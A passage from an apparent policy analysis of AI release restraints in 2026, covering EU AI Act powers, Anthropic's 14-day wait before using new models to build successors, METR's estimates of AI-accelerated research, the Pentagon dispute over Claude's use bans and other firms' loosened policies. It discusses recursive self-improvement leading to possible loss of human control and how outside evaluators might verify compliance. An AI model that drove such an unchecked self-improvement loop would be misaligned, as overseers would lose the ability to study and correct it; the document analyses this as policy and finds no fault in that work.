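The European Union has a clearer legal power over releases than the United States. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first evaluate the model and negotiate with the provider, and it can make the provider's commitments binding. A provider that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

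The Act doesn't require approval before release or set a general waiting period, so a developer can put a model on the European market and deal with the Commission's objections later. That makes the Commission's power more useful for withdrawing a hosted model than for containing an open-weight one. But the power is written into law, so developers know in advance who can act against them and can challenge a decision in court, which gives them much more certainty than Commerce's letter gave Anthropic.

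The EU has been less firm about the deadlines in the same law. Its strictest rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies could not be certain of the delay until six days before the first deadline.

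The Commission had proposed the postponement as part of a programme to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. It also did so because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, so competition was a stated reason but not clearly the decisive one. The postponement covers duties for particular uses of AI and did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It does show that a legislature can postpone a deadline it has written into law if it comes to see that deadline as a burden on its own industry.

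## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next one

Developers can still use their newest models for their own research when release is limited. A better model can speed up the research that produces a still better one, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new model in this research, and he asked Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer.

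### The rule and the proposed law

The rule covers each new Anthropic model that advances the frontier of capabilities. For 14 days after training ends, the company won't use the model in research on making later models more capable. Work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend), security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait over time, Reuters reports. Anthropic can still use its older models for any kind of research during the 14 days.

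The law Amodei wants would start with a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days" for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. According to Tech Trenches, only developers at or near the frontier would have to comply, and the proposal so far has no bill text, sponsor or committee.

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end is routine work such as writing code to filter data. Anthropic has used models for this for years, and he considers it unremarkable. At the other end, a model would build its successor, and that successor would build the next, without anyone intervening or understanding the work. He thinks AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let it. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between the two ends without listing forbidden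 tasks.

Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would stop the loop from accelerating out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next. The comparison is slightly generous, because a control rod absorbs neutrons so that each split atom goes on to split fewer others. A waiting period delays each model's improvement on the last but doesn't make that improvement smaller.

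### What a wait costs in research time

Without a wait, researchers switch to a new model as soon as it is ready, and their work speeds up by some factor r. With a wait of W days, they carry on at the old speed for those days and then switch. In W days with the old model they do what would have taken W/r days with the new one, so the wait sets them back by

W × (1 − 1/r) days.

Suppose research is 1.3 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take about 10.8 days (14/1.3) with the new one, so they lose about 3.2 days. The table shows the loss for other waits and speedups.

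| Research speed with the new model, relative to the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.2 days | 13.8 days | 20.8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The loss can never exceed the length of the wait. The formula assumes that research speed is what limits progress, that nobody rearranges the work around the wait, and that the wait ends before the next model is ready.

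That last assumption fails once the loop runs fast. For an extreme example, suppose each new model takes 60 days of research at the original speed, and each one doubles the speed of research. These are the days on which successive models would be ready:

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new model | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second | 90 | 97 | 120 |
| Third | 105 | 119 | 165 |
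| Fourth | 112.5 | 133.5 | 195 |

The 14-day wait adds seven days to each gap. This lengthens the gap between the first and second models by about a quarter, but nearly doubles the gap between the third and fourth, from 7.5 days to 14.5. A fixed wait therefore has the largest proportional effect when progress is already very fast, which is when people would most need the time. Even with the 90-day wait, the gaps still shrink, from 60 days to 45 to 30. If each model made research only 1.3 times as fast, three 14-day waits would delay the fourth model by less than 10 days.

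The wait would hardly matter if the new model were only slightly better at research than the old one, or if the next training run were waiting for chips, since faster research would not bring it forward. It would also hardly matter if the developer needed two weeks to test the model before letting staff use it anyway. Anthropic had already limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, so a 14-day rule might have added nothing for that model.

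The 14 days run from the end of training, but a model can be useful before then. Read literally, the published wording would let a developer use an unfinished version for research during the last weeks of training. A developer could also improve a model in steps too small to count individually as advancing the frontier. Nothing suggests that Anthropic plans to do either, but a law would have to deal with both.

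### How much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the size of the speed-up is METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Most of the METR staff who worked on it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

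A narrower calculation by METR supports the estimate. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration shows up in models that outsiders can't see, which are also the first models a waiting period would apply to.

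METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that models mainly assisted researchers and did not do the research on their own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

The doubling differs from the factor r in the formula because METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace in an earlier period, whereas r compares research using the newest model with research using the one just before it. If AI caused the whole doubling and four successive models contributed equally, each would have made research about 1.2 times as fast, and a 14-day wait would set research back by a little over two days. Informal staff polls suggest a larger factor. In October employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times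 as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic had also trained more than one model in the meantime. A factor of 2 for a single new model is therefore probably too high at present, and the 14-day rule probably sets Anthropic's research back by two to seven days per model.

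The waiting period could apply often. METR learned of three unreleased models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is roughly one every five or six weeks, though it isn't clear that Anthropic would have counted each as advancing the frontier. A 14-day wait would have ended before the next model finished training. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have lasted longer than the gaps between models, so researchers would usually have been working with a model one to three generations behind the newest.

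METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the acceleration may be smaller than it looks. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and automating more of the research could speed up progress even more. METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

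Outsiders can't do much to narrow these ranges because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's full report of about 100 pages. The redactions covered the detailed description of the data and, thezvi notes, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information from METR itself because it considered the information too sensitive. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said the company would publish its own analysis of the pace.

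### Whether 14 days is long enough

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of the self-improvement loop and the point at which Anthropic loses control, and that no progress happens during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the loss of control by 84 days, less than three months.

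He intends those assumptions to be generous, and they are more generous than they look because the older models keep working during the wait. Six waits would delay the last model by about 19 days with a factor of 1.3 per generation, and by up to 42 days with a factor of 2.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches a similar figure with a more detailed forecasting model. He works at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might automate its own development. These are his median estimates of how long each measure would delay two milestones:

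| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The first row assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. The second assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. His forecasting model predicts that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If he is roughly right, the waiting period would slow progress more than the pretraining delay, which received more attention. Nobody has observed any of the events his model forecasts, so the comparison between the two measures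 is more reliable than the estimated length of either delay.

Fourteen days is also a short time to study a model. It includes only ten working days, half the minimum that the EU's code gives outside evaluators. A 60-day wait would have been just long enough for the GPT-4 tester who found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

Amodei calls the rule a "first small step" and argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Lifland sees some value in practising the technique. The critics are right that 14 days offers little protection by itself, so the case for the rule depends on whether Anthropic learns from it and extends it.

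### Why Anthropic doesn't wait longer on its own

Häggström complains that Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt one without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome.

Anthropic might treat the two waits differently because the longer one would reduce its lead much faster. Suppose it leads a rival by 60 days, the rival doesn't wait, and each new model makes research 1.3 times as fast. A 14-day wait would shorten the lead by 3.2 days per model, so the lead would last through 18 models. A 90-day wait would shorten it by 20.8 days per model, so the lead would be gone by the third. If each model made research twice as fast, the lead would be gone by the end of the second 90-day wait. A law that made every US developer wait would avoid this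 problem within the United States.

Häggström's principle is most persuasive if a developer can postpone the danger by waiting alone. If a less careful rival takes the lead, the danger may arrive only a little later and be handled with less care. Anthropic made a similar argument when it weakened its promise to pause. But a leader that waits also stops pushing its rivals to keep up, and they learn less from its products if it releases them later. Neither side can currently show which effect would be larger.

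A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By Lifland's estimates, a 60-to-90-day wait could use up a large part of that lead before AI automated most office work. Lifland still wants a longer wait, because he thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The US lead is shorter than that, so he considers an international agreement necessary.

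He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He also prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. This would restrict research done with old models as well as new ones, while a waiting period restricts only research done with the newest.

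Amodei supports international coordination but not a pause. He worries about authoritarian states, and he also thinks AI can be built safely and that its benefits are too large to give up. thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and doesn't explain how he would learn he was wrong in time to stop. thezvi also thinks the American lead is large enough to make worries about China manageable.

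Lifland wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined, because the answer would make their disagreement much clearer. If Amodei said yes, they would differ mainly about whether China would agree and whether anyone could verify the agreement. If he said no, they would differ about how soon people can learn to build such systems safely, which a longer waiting period would not settle.

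### The exemption and the lack of an outside check

Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work counts as capabilities research and which is exempt safety work. That distinction is hard to make even in good faith. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A tool that searches training code for security flaws may also find ordinary bugs that slow the training down. The rule depends on what the research is "aimed at", which a record of computing jobs doesn't show.

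Anthropic could make the exemption easier to check by basing it on who uses the model instead of what they use it for. During the 14 days, only named safety and security teams would have access to the new model, and an access log would show whether anyone else had used it. This would block some useful safety work by other teams, and the exempt teams' findings could still help capabilities research. But it would leave much less to interpretation.

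Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, and it could judge that a model only slightly better than the last does not. It has made a similar judgment about a related threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, while the private version was less certain. The private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement wasn't clearly false, but it presented a borderline result as not crossing the threshold.

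thezvi has a similar worry about the safety reports that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic already has one framework that it wrote to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that the company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and use another in practice. He supports independent audits of such reports but doubts that they will have any "teeth". A legal waiting period would be easier to enforce than a report, since it has a fixed length, though only if the law defined when it started and what it covered.

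Nobody outside Anthropic is known to check whether the company observes the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't promise that anyone will log which jobs used the new model or publish the log. Amodei writes that an evaluator could judge whether work falls under the exemption. METR's embedded team could probably make that judgement with the access Anthropic has described, but neither organisation appears to have announced that checking this rule is part of the team's job.

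### The burden on smaller developers

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" let incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone else. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government testing, an embedded evaluator and a long wait, while a laboratory trying to reach the frontier has a fraction of the money.

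The objection is stronger against testing and evaluators than against the wait. Testing costs money whatever the company's size, while a wait mostly delays research, and delays it less if the developer has a good alternative model. A laboratory that is catching up may be able to use a leader's released model for research while its own new model waits. It might not have to wait at all if the law compared its model with the best in the industry instead of with its own previous one. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" doesn't make clear which comparison he means. Still, a 90-day wait could be more dangerous for a start-up with a few months of cash than for a large company.

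Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. An agency able to extend the wait "substantially" could in practice decide which companies advance and when. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for government decisions to block models, to avoid arbitrary judgements. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the risks are so hard to measure, but prefers them to letting the companies decide.

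The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic wants a law for its own benefit. Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter rules and that complying with the law should not shield a company from liability, which are odd terms for an incumbent seeking protection. But a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, leaked in October, would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. The text of a speed-limit bill would be better evidence of the company's aims than either Amodei's statements or the leaked draft.

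### Other developers, and what would show that the rule held

As of early December 2026, no other developer seems to have adopted a similar rule, although a company could have done so without announcing it. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. The statement doesn't commit OpenAI to delaying any use of a new model, and Tech Trenches notes that it sets no threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Google had not announced a waiting period either, although its employee Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement."

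If Anthropic keeps finishing a model every five or six weeks, the rule could apply eight or more times by the end of November 2027. To show that it had kept to the rule, the company would need to let an outside evaluator see:

- the date on which each new model finished training, and how Anthropic defined "finished";
- which models it decided did not advance the frontier, and why;
- the first date on which anyone used each model for capabilities research, according to access logs that the research teams can't edit;
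- a sample of the exempt work done during the 14 days;
- any waiver or change to the rule, with the date of the decision.

The evaluator could then publish how many times the rule had applied and how many times Anthropic had broken it, without naming the models or describing the research. A statement from Anthropic alone would be much weaker evidence, because the company would be judging for itself whether it was exempt and whether it had complied. Lengthening the wait would also be fairly good evidence of commitment, provided Anthropic didn't narrow the definition of a frontier model at the same time.

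Even a record of full compliance would be a limited test of restraint under competition, because at present Anthropic probably gives up no more than a week of research per model, less than many companies lose to an ordinary delay. The record would be more informative if a rival overtook Anthropic during a waiting period and Anthropic still waited the full 14 days.

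## Bans on particular uses when a customer or rival pushes back

Unlike a 14-day wait, a ban on a particular use has no end date. The developer has to uphold it each time it signs or renews a contract, and a large customer can ask for an exception every time. Extending or shortening such a ban means little, so only three of the five outcomes apply: the developer keeps the ban, waives it for someone, or rewrites it.

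A developer that bans a particular use gives up one kind of sale for as long as the ban lasts, whereas a delay postpones all of a model's sales for a while. The ban costs the developer almost nothing until a customer wants the forbidden use. In 2026 the US defence department wanted Anthropic to drop two bans, and the dispute went to two federal courts.

### What Anthropic's defence contracts forbade

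The best record of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). She lists most of the facts as undisputed, which makes them more reliable than either side's press statements.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were already looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

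The company gave a different kind of reason for each ban. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

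His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved, was mainly about reliability. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough and proper oversight did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but he says the department did not accept. This suggests the weapons ban could end once models are reliable enough and proper oversight exists, though neither condition has a set measure. The surveillance ban has no comparable condition, unless Congress changes the law enough to satisfy the company.

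Neither ban was technically enforced. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and the monitoring in its government model could not block anything or send results to the company. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a news report. Anthropic could refuse to delete the bans from the contract, but nobody outside the government could check whether the department obeyed them.

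### The deadline and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but not these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand beyond Anthropic by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

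Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He said one threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

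A serious argument supported the department's position. A military needs to know that a tool it buys will be available in an emergency, and elected governments, not companies, are supposed to decide how armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He took this as a claim to a role in approving operations, while Lin described it as an offer to relax the rules. Either way, a commander could reasonably object to depending on a phone call, and exceptions agreed in advance would have served both sides better.

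### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the defence department and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

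The formal documents were narrower. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers. The department's chief information officer then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the later appeal ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), gives 6 March.

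The two sides kept negotiating after the designation. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." This could mean that Anthropic was about to give way. Amodei wrote the next day that the talks had been about ways to serve the department within the two exceptions, or to leave smoothly, but the draft itself would be better evidence than his account.

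### Two courts, two designations

Hegseth had based the two designations on different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. The courts ruled in opposite directions, but their rulings don't formally contradict each other. The Washington dates below come from the court docket reproduced in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
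|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the penalties for the time being | 8 April: declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |
| Central finding | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department had ample support for finding a security risk |
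| Further review | In August, the government's appeal of the March ruling was on hold | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but said it could not punish a company for speaking publicly about the terms it wanted. She also found that the 2010 provision gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The department had first argued that the company might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models it had already delivered, the department said it was worried that the company might secretly tamper with a future version before delivery.

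Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the Washington majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear it would build in more. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. But they held that whether the 2018 law applies depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

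If that reasoning stands, the department could in principle exclude any large developer on similar grounds, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. A use ban is then safest when the government doesn't mind it. The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't make use bans illegal or keep Anthropic out of the rest of the federal government.

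*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department was already moving its classified work to other models and expected to finish within weeks. The 180 days, counted from 5 March, had ended on 1 September, so the department seems to have missed its own deadline, perhaps partly because of the California injunction. Replacing a supplier took it more than six months, even under a direct order to hurry.

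The case was still open in late November. On 18 November, the government asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small number of cases to base a forecast on.

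Michael has not softened his position. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These bans are much wider than the two in the court record. The record also shows that Anthropic had supported military work under its existing terms. Freedom Bunker also repeats CNBC's report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

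### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the California court that the full penalties would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

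The forecast comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to give the court a large number. Lin's injunction also prevented much of the loss, and the government pointed out that the company's valuation had gone up in the meantime. Anthropic still listed its shares in November, so the dispute did not ruin it. The refusal may also have attracted employees and customers who agreed with it.

This case remains the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will keep a limit even when penalized for it. An opponent set the deadline and imposed the penalties, and a court recorded both, whereas Anthropic set the terms of its delayed training run itself. The outcome is "kept" for the two bans and closer to "rewritten" for the restrictions that Anthropic, under pressure from a customer, agreed to drop during the talks.

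### Whether a rival's readiness mattered

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the penalties, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. According to press reports, xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard a few days earlier.

Altman said OpenAI's agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, which sounds much like Anthropic's position. The contract language OpenAI published was weaker. It allowed all lawful purposes and barred AI from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a passage in early March against intentional surveillance of Americans.

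A clause that refers to existing law or policy adds little, because the department can rewrite its policy, while a separate contractual ban still applies if the law or policy changes. OpenAI replied that it had better means of enforcement, because its models would run in the cloud with its own safeguards and cleared OpenAI staff involved. That is a fair point against Anthropic, whose stricter wording wasn't backed by technical controls. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered view. Outsiders can't settle the argument because they can't see the full contract or how the department uses the models.

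OpenAI's readiness did not change Anthropic's rule. Amodei refused after Hegseth told him about the other suppliers, and Anthropic repeated after the penalties that no punishment would change its position on either use. It was still fighting the designation in October. Employees of OpenAI and Google, signing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

The rivals did change what the ban achieved. As in Commey's model of delayed release, one company's restriction holds back a determined customer only until it finds a substitute. Anthropic's ban could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but not other companies' models. Hegseth's threat to go elsewhere was also believable only because there were other suppliers, so competition strengthened the customer's position even though no competitor pressured Anthropic directly.

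### The bans that OpenAI and Google loosened earlier

Both companies had once promised more than Anthropic was defending in 2026. They gave up those promises without any public ultimatum.

| | OpenAI's usage policies, January 2024 | Google's AI principles, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording | Prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms |
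| New wording | Prohibits using the service to harm oneself or others, for example to "develop or use weapons" | Promises appropriate human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights |
| Reason given | Clearer rules, and room for national security work that fits the company's mission | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI |
| Outcome | Rewritten | Rewritten |

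OpenAI changed its usage policy page on 10 January 2024, and The Intercept reported two days later that the ban on military uses was gone. The company said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it had been unclear whether the old wording allowed such work.

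This complaint about the old rule is reasonable, because a ban on everything "military" covers even the payroll of an army hospital. But OpenAI removed the whole category when it could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Its policy still banned developing weapons, though software that helps shoot down drones comes close to what the ban prohibits.

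When OpenAI gave its reasons for the change, it named a government customer and a project but no rival. Pressure or opportunity from a customer therefore explains the change better than competition does.

In June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it pledged not to pursue, after thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It also decided not to renew its Maven contract. Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that supports national security, among other aims.

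The evidence that competition played a part is stronger here. Google gave it as a reason at the time, and two rivals had recently expanded their defence work. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies, and Anthropic joined the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud division to supply Claude to them. But Manyika and Hassabis described competition between countries, and no internal record connects the decision to either rival. The wish for defence contracts would explain it about as well, and Google won one worth up to $200 million five months later. Competition probably contributed, along with a customer's demand.

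Violations of the new wording are also harder to prove. A critic could show that Google had violated the old principles by pointing to a Google weapon, but would now have to show that the company's oversight was not "appropriate", and Google decides what counts as appropriate.

Differences between the bans partly explain the contrast with Anthropic. OpenAI's covered a whole sector and Google's a wide class of products, so each company had to turn down more business every year. Anthropic had already allowed most military uses before 2026 and was defending two narrow exceptions, which by its own account had never interfered with the military's use of Claude. Publicity also made it harder for Anthropic to back down. A company can edit a web page without much embarrassment, but Amodei could hardly have accepted the clause on 27 February after saying publicly the day before that his conscience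 forbade it.

### Bans written into law

A customer can't negotiate its way out of a ban in a statute, and a rival can't win business by ignoring it, at least if the authorities enforce it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances, with similar effects;
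- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
- building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinion;
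- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

The EU AI Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the fines for breaking them since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks a prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That percentage is more than twice the maximum for a developer that defies an order to withdraw a general-purpose model. The Act also sets out its exceptions in advance, which the telephone arrangement between Anthropic and the Pentagon did not.

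Enforcement began slowly. National authorities are responsible for most of it, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs. No authority is known to have fined anyone under Article 5 that year. Companies may have quietly dropped forbidden products, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of whether the prohibitions work. The prohibitions count as kept in the sense that they took effect on time and the EU did not postpone them when it postponed its rules on high-risk uses, but how well they restrain anyone is still largely unknown.

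Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from billions of images scraped from the internet. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintained that European law did not apply to it, and the Dutch regulator complained that the earlier fines had not changed its behaviour. Even large fines have little effect on a company like Clearview, which has no offices or assets within the regulators' reach.

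The AI Act would not have protected Anthropic's two bans either, because it exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. European legislators left those uses to national governments, which are also the customers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the dispute could not have taken this shape in Europe, but if that is right, Article 5 of the Act is not the reason. Amodei says mass surveillance with AI is legal in the United States only because the law has not caught up. A statute could bind every supplier at once, unlike Anthropic's contracts, but Congress would probably have to pass it over the objections of the department that wanted the restriction removed.

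## Fixed waiting periods in other fields

Software makers, merging companies, virus researchers and drug reviewers have all worked to fixed periods while someone had a reason to hurry, and most of these fields have a longer record of doing so than AI does. Merging companies and virus researchers could not proceed before a set date. Drug reviewers have a deadline, and the best-known rule on software flaws sets one date of each kind.

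### Ninety days to fix a software flaw

Google's Project Zero team looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Its *90+30 policy* sets a deadline for the vendor to patch a flaw and an earliest date for the team to publish the details. The team reports the flaw to the vendor privately, and the vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team waits another 30 days before publishing, so that users can install the patch. If the vendor has no patch by day 90, the team publishes the details then.

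A vendor that will finish by day 104 can ask for a 14-day grace period. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days, with a possible three more.

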